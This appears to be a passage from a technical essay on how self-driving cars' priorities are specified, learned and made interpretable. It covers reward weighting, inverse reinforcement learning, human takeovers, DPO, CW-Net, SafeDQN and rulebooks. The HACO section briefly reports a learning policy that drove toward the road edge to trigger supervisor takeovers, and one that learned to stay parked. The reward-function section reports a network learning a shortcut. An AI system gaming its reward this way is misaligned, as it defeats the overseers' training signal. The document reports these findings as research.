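In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) reaches a similar position through ethics. Much of the writing on the ethics of self-driving cars concerns the trolley problem, in which a bystander must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Roff argues that this problem misrepresents how cars make decisions and distracts from choices that matter more.

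She models a self-driving car as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The car can never observe the full state of the world, because its sensors have limited range, other objects block their view and the scene changes while the computer is processing it. The car therefore maintains a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in. It updates this belief as new readings arrive and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all future steps. The value function gives the total reward expected from a belief rather than from a known state.

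A driving policy makes many decisions under uncertainty, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem makes one and knows exactly what each option will cause. The policy's earlier decisions also affect which emergencies the car faces. For example, a car that slows down on a street full of parked vans may never have to choose whom to hit.

Engineers could not simply train a car to give the right answer to such dilemmas either. Roff estimates that a learning system would need hundreds or even thousands of practice runs at each dilemma, with the right answer already specified, but philosophers have not agreed on one. She doubts that surveys would settle the matter, because what people think may differ from what is right. People also choose inconsistently in well-known experiments on risk.

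Designers must decide how to trade one objective against another when they conflict, as when saving energy would make passengers less comfortable, to use Roff's example. She adds that the mathematical method for combining objectives favours some kinds of behaviour over others. In a weighted sum, for instance, a large gain in speed can make up for a small loss of safety, but it cannot if the car must first meet a minimum standard of safety. Roff thinks it absurd to give the car itself a moral obligation not to kill, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

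Roff argues convincingly that the choice of objective affects every journey, while trolley cases almost never arise, but she does not show that a good objective is enough. She warns that POMDPs are often too complex to solve exactly, that approximate solutions are not guaranteed to give the best action, and that a learning system may act in unforeseen ways when it meets something new. Some of the effects she cares about also lie outside any training objective. She worries, for example, that retailers will send automated deliveries to affluent districts and neglect poor areas far from grocery shops, and no reward for individual trajectories could correct that.

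### LeCun's objective-driven systems

Quartz counts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, among those who have abandoned the idea of interpretability, but does not quote him. His own statements support a narrower position. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls for AI systems that can reason and plan and yet are "steerable and safe". He notes that objectives also drive human and animal behaviour.

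*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, describes how such a system would work. The system has a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. Someone specifies the state they want, and an optimisation procedure searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. The system therefore uses the objective while it is running, whereas an ordinary trained policy retains only the effects that the objective had on its weights during training.

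If LeCun's design worked for driving, engineers could change a car's priorities without retraining it. Hydra-MDP++, the planner that grades a fixed set of candidate trajectories, already allows something similar, because engineers can change how much each grade counts when the planner picks a trajectory.

LeCun also says in the interview that useful predictive models are "not necessarily models that explain anything". He is talking about science, where a learned model may predict a complex system faster and well enough without reducing it to equations. He differs from Weinberger on simplification, and thinks intelligence depends on abstractions that leave out whatever cannot be predicted. A network that learns its own abstraction may discard a great deal and still be unreadable, since nothing in its training makes it keep the details people would use to describe the scene.

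LeCun's best example for the debate about cars is automatic emergency braking, which uses neural networks to recognise what is in front of the car. He says that Europe has made these systems mandatory and credits them with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. He does not present this as an argument about explanation, but it is close to Weinberger's proposal, in which regulators require a function and anyone can judge it by the number of crashes. But emergency braking has one narrow aim, whereas a self-driving car has many conflicting ones.

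### Three ways past a double-parked van

An example with invented numbers shows what it means to set priorities. A van double-parked on a two-way street is blocking the car's lane, so the car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass. A planner has produced three trajectories and scored each from 0 to 1 on collision risk, progress and comfort.

| Trajectory | Collision risk | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
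| Wait behind the van | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Pass slowly, leaving a wide gap | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Pass quickly, leaving a narrow gap | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The designer combines the three numbers into one score S, in which w sets how much collision risk counts:

$$S = \text{progress} + 0.5 \times \text{comfort} - w \times \text{risk}$$

| Trajectory | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 2 | Score with w = 6 |
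|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.525 | 0.45 | **0.25** |
| Pass slowly | 0.925 | **0.70** | 0.10 |
| Pass quickly | **1.00** | 0.40 | −1.20 |

The car passes quickly if w is below 0.8, passes slowly if w is between 0.8 and 4.5, and waits if w is higher. Its sensors, its predictions and the street are the same in all three cases. Its behavior differs only because of how much risk someone decided to accept for the sake of progress. An explanation method could correctly report each time that the car was responding to the van and to the chance of oncoming traffic.

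The simplest way to put that decision into a policy is to write the score by hand and use it as the reward, as developers do with PDMS. A simulator scores each trajectory the policy produces, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The designer can read, publish and change the score's weights.

A designer who does not want to choose a weight w for risk can set a limit on risk instead. A limit of 0.2 rules out the quick pass however much time it saves, and of the other two options, the slow pass scores better on progress and comfort. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm usually imposes such a limit by adjusting w, raising it while the policy's average risk is above the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit.

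Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, compared a fixed penalty for collisions with a limit on collisions in a driving simulator. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, a policy trained under the penalty averaged 3.41 collisions per test drive and reached its destination in 69% of drives. Under the limit, the average fell to 1.18, but the policy completed only 51% of its drives, so the trade-off between safety and progress remained.

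### Inferring priorities from how people drive

Few people could say what w should be, but they show something about it whenever they drive. Imitation learning copies their path without working out what made it good. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that in emergency braking, a distance-based loss penalises stopping too late no more than stopping too early.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a driver's priorities by looking for a reward function under which the recorded driving is better than the alternatives. If a driver passed the double-parked van slowly, and that was the best of the three options by her own priorities, then her w is between 0.8 and 4.5. Recordings from other streets would narrow the range.

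Since real drivers do not always take the best option, a common version of the method assumes only that they take better ones more often. The probability of each trajectory τ grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_w(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_w(\tau')}}$$

The method then chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Engineers can apply the resulting reward to streets that the recordings of human driving don't cover.

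A single choice can fit several sets of priorities. Suppose another driver gives risk a weight of only 0.5 but doubles the weight of comfort to 1. She also passes slowly, because that trajectory scores 1.325 under her weights, against 1.25 for passing quickly and 0.975 for waiting. To tell the two drivers apart, we would need a street where the smoothest path is not the safest one. Explaining a policy raises the same difficulty, because several causes can produce one decision. The method also assumes that drivers want whatever they habitually do, including any bad habits.

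### Learning from takeovers

A person can also correct the policy while it is learning. Li and colleagues designed a method for this, called HACO, which uses no hand-written reward. A human supervisor sits at a steering wheel and watches the policy drive in a simulator. When the car is about to do something dangerous or is making no progress, she presses a paddle and drives it herself for a while.

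HACO turns each takeover into information about value. Let Q be the estimated value of taking a certain action in a certain situation, aₙ the action the policy chose and aₕ the action the supervisor took instead. The indicator I equals 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts φ, the weights of the network that estimates Q, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,I(s, a_n)\,\big(Q_\phi(s, a_n) - Q_\phi(s, a_h)\big)\big]$$

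This lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the supervisor's. Another term passes these values back to earlier actions, so an action gains value if it leads to a situation where the supervisor's preferred actions are available. The policy learns to choose high-value actions, and a bonus for variety keeps it exploring the actions the supervisor allows.

In the van example, a supervisor would probably take over if the car started the quick pass and might also take over if it waited too long, but she would never have to put a number on w.

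The main experiments used 50 simulated driving scenes for training and another 50 for testing. In the results below, a safety violation is a collision with another vehicle or an obstacle. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, behaviour cloning is plain imitation, and GAIL rewards a policy when a second network cannot distinguish its driving from the human recordings.

| Driver | Source of its priorities | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
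|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.16 | 98% |
| SAC | Hand-written reward with a penalty for collisions | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC | Hand-written reward with a limit on collisions | 1,000,000 | about 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| Behaviour cloning | One hour of recorded human driving | 36,000 | none | 1.00 | 1% |
| GAIL | One hour of recorded human driving | 36,000 | about 3,700 | 4.42 | 13% |
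| HACO | Human takeovers | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |

After about 50 minutes of training, HACO matched the best policy trained on a hand-written reward, with the supervisor in control for a little over a quarter of the steps. It learned from about 3% as much driving and had about 1% as many collisions during training. The hand-written reward was also a poor measure of driving quality. On average, the first SAC policy scored higher on it than the human expert (387 against 358), although the policy collided more than four times as often and completed fewer drives. The expert's scores varied a lot between drives, so the difference in average scores may be partly chance.

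During training, HACO's policy benefits from the supervisor's good driving as well as its own, so HACO penalises it for each takeover, depending on how much its action differed from hers. When Li and colleagues removed this penalty, the policy learned to head straight for the edge of the road, because doing so made the supervisor take over. It completed none of its test drives, where nobody was there to take over. When they made the penalty the same for every takeover, the policy learned to stay parked where it started. Li and colleagues think the supervisor's reaction time caused this, because by the time she pressed the paddle, the car was sometimes already doing the right thing and was penalised for it.

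Taking priorities from a human therefore still requires careful design. The supervisor's habits also affected the policy, which drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. Each experiment used one person, the main result comes from three runs, and most of the experiments with parts removed ran only once. In a second simulator, CARLA, HACO completed only 35% of its test drives, the same as PPO with a hand-written reward, though HACO needed 8,000 steps and PPO needed 500,000.

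### Learning from comparisons

Comparing two trajectories takes less skill than driving, and people can do it without being in the car. Suppose a judge looks at the three ways past the van. If she prefers the slow pass to the quick one, her w is above 0.8. If she prefers the slow pass to waiting, her w is below 4.5. She is then shown a fourth trajectory that passes at moderate speed, with a risk of 0.25, progress of 0.80 and comfort of 0.70. If she still prefers the slow pass, her w is above 1.5. These three judgements narrow w to between 1.5 and 4.5 without her having to think about numbers.

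Different people will give different answers, and one person may change her mind. The Bradley-Terry model handles this by assuming that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their rewards r:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_1)}}{e^{r(\tau_1)} + e^{r(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

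Two trajectories with equal rewards split the votes evenly. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward gets about 73% of the votes. This is the same formula used for imperfect drivers, but with only two options.

Suppose that 77 of 100 people prefer the slow pass to the quick one, and 73 of 100 prefer it to waiting. Let r = kS, where k measures how reliably people choose the trajectory with the higher score. The slow pass scores 0.25w − 0.20 more than the quick pass and 0.45 − 0.10w more than waiting, so

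$$k\,(0.25w - 0.20) = \ln\tfrac{77}{23} \approx 1.21, \qquad k\,(0.45 - 0.10w) = \ln\tfrac{73}{27} \approx 0.99$$

The solution is w ≈ 2 and k ≈ 4. A car with that weight passes slowly. The fit treats the 23 people who preferred the quick pass as if they had made random errors, even if they consistently care more about time than the others. It can also set weights only for terms that someone has already put in the score.

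Developers can replace the three-term score with a network that takes in a whole trajectory and outputs r, train it on many such comparisons, and then use it as the reward. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which researchers first developed for language models, skips the separate reward network. It starts from the usual post-training problem, in which the policy π should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy. If β sets the price of moving away, measured by the KL divergence between the two policies, the best possible policy for a scene x is

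$$\pi^{*}(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards in the same scene, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If the judge preferred trajectory τ_w and rejected τ_l, training minimises the negative log of the probability of that choice:

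$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right)$$

When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred trajectory more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the reference policy does.

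DPO is simpler than training a reward network and then running reinforcement learning, but it makes the car's priorities harder to inspect. With a hand-written score, anyone can look up how much collision risk counts. After DPO, engineers can compute the reward that a policy implies for a trajectory, up to a constant for each scene, but that reward is a single number with no separate terms for risk, progress and comfort. Weinberger wants the public to decide what cars should optimise. People can do that directly with a written score, but with DPO they would have to do it by choosing who makes the comparisons and which trajectories those judges see.

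### Rules as the judge

Shang and colleagues used DPO to make a driving policy safer. Their policy, DriveDPO, takes camera images and LiDAR data and assigns a probability to each of 8,192 candidate trajectories, which they got by grouping recorded human trajectories. They trained it on about 103,000 NAVSIM samples and tested it on about 12,000 others.

No person compared any trajectories for DriveDPO. Human priorities enter through the recorded driving and through the rules in PDMS. In the first stage of training, each candidate's target probability depends on both:

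$$p(\tau_i) \propto \text{Sim}(\tau_i)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(\tau_i)$$

Sim measures how close the candidate is to the path the human took. The exponent gives this closeness little weight. Cutting a candidate's similarity to a tenth lowers its target probability by only about 21%, whereas halving its PDMS lowers it by 50%. A candidate that causes a collision with a road user has a PDMS of 0, so its target probability is zero however close it is to the human's path.

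The second stage uses DPO. For each scene, Shang and colleagues sample 1,024 trajectories from the policy. They prefer the one with the highest combined score and reject the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. The trajectory with the lowest score is often so bad that the policy would learn little from the comparison. Beside the double-parked van, the rejected trajectory might almost follow the recorded driver's path but end in a collision with an oncoming car, so the policy has to learn a difference that a distance-based loss misses.

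| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human path only | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 87.2 |
| Human path and rules | 88.8 |
| Human path and rules, then DPO rejecting the lowest-scoring trajectory | 89.3 |
| Human path and rules, then DPO rejecting a human-like but unsafe one | 90.0 |

The rules contributed most of the improvement over imitation. But the policy trained on rules alone scored lower on PDMS, its only target, than the policy that also learned from human driving. It made the most progress but caused more collisions and left smaller safety margins. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving that ignores what humans intended. Human recordings seem to have helped the policy meet the written objective and also supplied priorities that the objective lacks.

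DriveDPO's final score was the highest among comparable methods in 2025, about two points above the best rivals, though later planners have scored higher. Shang and colleagues used PDMS both to choose the training pairs and to grade the result, and they acknowledge that it cannot capture every risk.

They also retrained their policy for the closed-loop test Bench2Drive. The policy got the best driving score of the five methods they compared, 62.0 against 59.9 for the next best, TCP. It completed 30.6% of routes within the time limit and without a violation, compared with 30.0% for TCP, a difference of one or two routes. Its comfort score is nearly perfect on NAVSIM, but on Bench2Drive it was 26.8, well below the 43.6 and 46.0 of two older imitation-trained planners, so passengers who care about a smooth ride might not prefer it.

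### A language model as the judge

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) got their comparisons from a vision-language model. Most of the team works at Waymo, the robotaxi company. They started with a network trained on a large internal dataset to predict how cars and other road users move. They then refined its predictions for the self-driving car itself on 2,037 examples from a public Waymo dataset and tested it on 479 others.

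For each example, the network proposes 12 trajectories. The vision-language model receives a panoramic view from the front cameras with four earlier frames, along with a drawing of each trajectory on an overhead map, the car's speed and its route instruction. The model is prompted to describe the surroundings, identify the important objects, predict what they will do, list the risks and recommend a manoeuvre before it picks a trajectory. Training pairs the chosen trajectory with each of the 11 others and averages the DPO loss over these pairs.

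Xu and colleagues used human ratings only to test the refined network, through a rater feedback score that measures agreement with preferences people had recorded for the test scenes. The refined network scored 11.94% higher than the original, and its average distance from the recorded path fell by 10.01%. It also did better than a version trained to imitate the trajectory that human raters had scored highest. This may be because a comparison, unlike a single good example, also shows the network what to avoid.

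The vision-language model's choices agreed with human preferences better than the original network's most likely trajectory did, which supports using the model as a cheap substitute for human judges. But it could agree with people on average and still differ from them systematically in rare scenes, and 479 examples can contain only a few of those. Neither measure involves the car driving in traffic, so the results show that its plans moved closer to what people prefer, but not whether it would have fewer crashes.

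Human feedback can also help train the policy itself. Shang and colleagues describe TrajHF, a method that uses this feedback to match human driving styles, but they note that TrajHF does not explicitly address safety.

Human priorities also enter VL-DPO before the test, through the prompt. The prompt's writers chose to ask about risks before asking for a trajectory, and a prompt that began with the passenger's schedule might have led to different choices. The vision-language model also writes out its reasoning, so a person can check individual choices and discard bad ones before training uses them. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage over letting a vision-language model control the car, where its decisions would be harder to interpret. The network that drives the car produces no such reasoning, and its learned preferences are spread across its weights.

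## The case for making the value function readable

Even if a manufacturer publishes its whole reward function, the car's individual decisions may be impossible to interpret, because after training only the reward's effects on the weights remain. Some researchers want to keep a readable version of the objective inside the planner. Each time the car chooses a trajectory, the planner would compute scores that a person can read, and those scores would determine the choice. Anyone who wanted to know why the car waited behind a van could look up how the planner had scored waiting and passing.

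### Rudin's objection to explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She points out that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model it describes in every case. If it did, nobody would need the original model. A simple model that agrees with a network in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are.

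Saliency maps have a related weakness. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks much like the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

People accept these weaknesses because they assume, wrongly in Rudin's view, that a readable model would be less accurate. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. She thinks such cases are common, because when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. For some high-stakes decisions, she would forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well.

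Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. A driving policy starts from pixels and laser measurements, and nobody has found a short list of rules that turns those into good driving. For images, she favours deep networks with a readable step, for example one that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. In a car, the step that scores the options is the obvious one to make readable, because priorities enter the decision there.

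### Is the goal simpler than the route?

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, also argue for inspecting the objective, because a learned reward function may be easier to understand than the policy that maximises it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If a friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict where you will end up, because "get to the airport" is much simpler than the knowledge of how to get there. They expect this difference in complexity to grow, because policies will become more complex as they become more capable, while human objectives will stay about as complex as they are now.

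Inspecting the reward can also help engineers locate a fault. If a policy trained on a learned reward drives badly, they can't tell from the driving alone whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to maximise it. Suppose a system learns its reward from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It might learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is never the reason to brake. An engineer who found this error in the reward could correct it before training a policy.

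The airport argument is weaker for driving than for finding a route. "Get to the airport" leaves out how much risk to accept on the way, and penalising near misses requires detecting them, which takes much of the same perception as driving. The argument also applies only to the reward function. The value function in the strict sense depends on everything the car and the surrounding traffic will do next, so it may be no easier to read than the policy.

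Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on simple games. They trained networks to predict the reward, then examined them with saliency maps and hand-made inputs. In one game, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. The network received pictures of the grid before and after each move. The game's code uses both pictures because the agent hides the goal by covering it, but the saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second. The researchers guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they deleted the goal from the picture, the network output about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it output about 0, even though the agent had just reached the first.

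Michaud and colleagues found that an agent trained on this faulty reward in a grid with two goals performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. They add that the flaw would be disastrous in a grid containing an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The reward network depended mainly on the on-screen score, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the score. A policy trained on the noisy reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

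Readers of a learned reward face a further difficulty, which is that very different rewards can call for the same behaviour. If Φ assigns any number to each state, then replacing the reward R with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a car earns a reward only on arrival, γ is 1, and Φ is minus the distance to the destination. The new reward also pays for every metre by which the car gets closer. The two functions look like different priorities, but they favour the same driving. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods flag many differences that don't affect the policy. They also warn that the methods can miss real problems and so give engineers a false sense of security.

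These were toy problems, and the researchers knew the true rewards. The grid experiment still counts against part of the airport argument, because the network learned the wrong objective even though the right one could be stated in a sentence. Engineers can require a learned reward to use terms that people have named in advance, instead of deciphering it afterwards.

### CW-Net

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) does this with CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. The researchers came from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. *Nature* published a later version of the preprint in September 2026.

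The work began with a planner that receives a description of the road users, the map and the route from separate perception software, and does not process camera images itself. The planner proposes candidate trajectories and summarises each one, together with the scene, as a list of numbers z. A final layer R turns each summary into a reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward. Motional had trained the planner by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of expert driving, so the reward measures how closely a candidate resembles what a human would do.

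CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones:

$$\text{original: } r_i = R(z_i) \qquad\qquad \text{CW-Net: } c_i = C(z_i),\quad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

For each candidate i, the concept classifier C estimates how likely the situation is to belong to each of several named types, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new reward layer R′ receives only these concept values, so anything that affects the choice between candidates must pass through them. For this reason, Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful.

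Training CW-Net changes only its two new layers and leaves the rest of the network frozen. The classifier learned from labelled scenarios, and the reward layer learned to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. CW-Net therefore reproduces the original planner's priorities, including any faults, but a company can add it to an existing planner without retraining the whole network.

On nuPlan, a large closed-loop benchmark, the original planner was competitive with the top entries to an earlier challenge, though somewhat weak at moving off from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed the driving results by about 1% or less. The concept classifier did much less well, with an average recall of 77% and an average precision of 23% on recordings it had not trained on. It caught most real instances of a concept, but when it reported one, it was wrong more than three times out of four.

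The team then installed CW-Net in a real car, with a display showing the concepts as percentages. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel on a closed course or private lot. Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood what the planner was doing.

| What the car did | What the driver assumed | What the display showed | What a check found |
|---|---|---|---|
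| Kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone | The zone caused the stop | "Close to another vehicle" was high | After the driver moved the car away from parked vehicles, the reading fell and the car drove on |
| Braked beside a traffic cone | The cone caused the stop | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop | With the cone removed, the car stopped in the same place with a similar reading |
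| Stopped safely for a cyclist | The planner had responded to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system stopped the car |

The cyclist case matters most for the wider debate. The car stopped every time, so anyone judging it by results would have passed it. The display gave the driver a reason to doubt the planner, and the driver began switching to self-driving mode at lower speeds. Engineers could also have found the fault by logging each time the backup overrode the planner, but the driver had no such log.

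The display did not show why the planner ignored cyclists. A later analysis found that the planner's input lacked suitable information about them, and the preprint's conclusion suggests that the training data may also have contained too few cyclists. In the traffic cone case, the display accurately showed that the planner had treated an empty stretch of road as a scene with a stopped vehicle, but again did not show why.

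In an online study, 120 people went through simulations of the same three situations. Half saw CW-Net's explanations and half saw generic ones, and then everyone rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference. This was an easy test of understanding, though, because people who realised the driver was wrong could give a low rating even if they couldn't have predicted what the car would do next. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that later, larger online studies, based on real driving in Las Vegas, did find that the explanations improved people's predictions.

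The evidence from the road is narrower. The team chose three notable situations in which the display helped, and did not count how often it would have misled a driver. With a precision of 23%, false readings could be common. The faithfulness guarantee also does not cover the pick-up zone, where the team used a post hoc variant of CW-Net. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for Motional, Tomov (2026) says the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", so there was more for explanations to reveal than there might be in a finished product. He also mentions tests on public roads around Las Vegas, whereas the preprint describes only private sites.

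CW-Net also makes the objective only partly readable. The display showed which concepts were active but not how much reward each one added or took away, so a driver could not learn from it how the planner traded safety against progress.

### Separate estimates of risk and utility

Two cars might both wait behind the double-parked van for different reasons. In the earlier example, the slow pass had a collision risk of 0.15. One car estimates that risk correctly but gives risk a weight of 6, so waiting scores 0.25 and the slow pass scores 0.10. The other car uses a weight of 2 but overestimates the risk at 0.40, so waiting scores 0.45 and the slow pass scores 0.20. The first car needs different priorities, and the second needs a better risk estimate. An engineer couldn't tell which car had which problem from the trajectories or total scores, but could tell immediately by reading each car's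 risk estimate separately.

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, built a policy called SafeDQN on this principle. A conventional value-based policy has one network that estimates the total future reward Q of each action. SafeDQN adds a second network that estimates future collision costs, Q_C, and combines the two:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a)$$

(The paper prints a plus sign, but a collision has a positive cost, so the risk has to be subtracted.) The car takes the action with the highest total. Designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts λ to try to meet it. Schmidt and colleagues also chose inputs and actions that people can follow. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and it can change lane, keep going or choose one of a few target speeds.

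They tested SafeDQN in six simulated scenarios, selecting policies from the safest tenth of each training run. In five scenarios, SafeDQN's selected policies had no crashes, while PPO's crashed in 2% to 18% of drives. In the sixth, an ordinary stretch of highway, SafeDQN crashed in 18% of drives. It earned a higher reward than PPO on left and right turns but much less at the roundabout (44 against 118). The separate estimates therefore allowed good driving but did not guarantee it.

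A separate risk estimate also lets engineers check whether the policy can recognise danger. In the three city scenarios, the estimator flagged between 93% and 96% of the actions that led immediately to a crash, and at least 97% of its warnings were right. On the highway stretch where SafeDQN crashed most, only 21% of the warnings were right, which gives engineers a place to start investigating. The check covers only crashes that immediately follow an action, so it leaves out dangers that take several seconds to develop.

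The reading on the risk estimator has a more precise meaning than its name suggests. Schmidt and colleagues train it with the rule

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$$

where c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The minimum means that the estimate assumes the car will drive as safely as possible after the current action. The real car will sometimes accept more risk in exchange for progress, so the reading can understate the danger of what it is about to do. An alternative version based both estimates on the actions the car would really prefer, but its results were mixed. It earned more at the roundabout and crashed in 38% of drives on the difficult highway.

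Schmidt and colleagues then applied Integrated Gradients to the risk estimate alone, to find which nearby cars affected it most. Many of their policies relied sensibly on cars that were close or might cross the vehicle's path. The estimates were also sensitive to small changes in the input, which could be reasonable in heavy traffic or could cause errors. Separating the objective into parts can therefore make black-box explanation methods more useful, because each attribution map describes one named quantity.

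### Cost maps

Planners that choose among trajectories can also display their scores on the road itself. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, trained a network on laser measurements and maps to give a cost to every position around the car at each moment over the next few seconds. The planner samples many trajectories the car could physically follow, adds up the costs along each one and picks the cheapest:

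$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t} c_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The network learns these costs from human driving. Training compares the path the human took with the alternatives and adjusts the map until the human's path has a lower cost by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that are far from the human's path or break traffic rules, so the network learns to assign those especially high costs.

For the double-parked van, the map would probably show a high cost on the van. The cost of the oncoming lane would rise and fall over time with the traffic the network predicted there. If the car waited, an engineer could see which stretch of road had too high a cost, and when. The map looks like a saliency map, but it is more trustworthy in one respect, because it contains the numbers the planner used to choose what to do.

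The cost map still shows where cost is high but not why. A high cost in the oncoming lane could reflect an approaching car, the rule against crossing the centre line, or a habit of the recorded drivers. The map also doesn't show comfort, because harsh braking depends on how one position follows another, not on any single position. Zeng and colleagues' network also output the objects it detected and their predicted movements, but the cost map did not have to agree with them. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) calculates costs directly from a forecast of where each class of road user will be, so an engineer can trace a high cost to a predicted pedestrian or vehicle. Planners with one output per score component, such as Hydra-MDP++, replace the map with a label for each part of the score.

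### Rules in order of priority

Most people can say that not hitting someone matters more than staying in lane, but they would struggle to say how many minutes of delay justify a 1% greater risk of a collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) proposes writing a car's objective as priorities of the first kind. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority.

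Not all the rules need a fixed order. A company could rank safety above everything and leave a regulator to decide whether lane rules come before comfort. Until someone decides, the rulebook may be unable to rank two trajectories. This can help public debate by showing which question remains open, but someone has to answer it before the car can drive.

If a strict ranking always puts lower risk first, the car waits behind the van, because waiting has a risk of 0.05 and even the slow pass has a risk of 0.15. It will wait for an hour if necessary, since no amount of progress can make up for any extra risk. Designers can avoid this by making the safety rule a limit on risk, such as the 0.2 used earlier, which lets the car pass slowly. But someone has to choose that limit, and the choice matters as much as the ranking.

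Pass-or-fail rules can also serve as a training reward. If three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, satisfying the top rule adds more reward than satisfying both of the others, so the total always follows the ranking. PDMS is roughly similar, since no amount of progress can make up for a collision with a road user.

A city council would probably find a ranked list the easiest form of objective to discuss. But if engineers use the list only as a training reward, the trained policy is no easier to read. The car's decisions stay readable only if the planner also checks its candidates against the list while the car is driving.

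### Teaching people what a car is optimising

Passengers may never look at a cost map or a list of rules. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) let people infer a car's priorities from well-chosen examples of its driving. In one scenario they describe, a car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn and suddenly brakes to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car weights safety much more heavily than speed will expect this, but one who doesn't know may be frightened.

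The method reverses inverse reinforcement learning. The car's objective is already known, and a person has to infer it. Huang and colleagues represent the objective as a weighted sum of features, including distance to the other car, acceleration and turning, with weights θ. They model the person as starting with many possible values of θ and updating their beliefs after each example ξ:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

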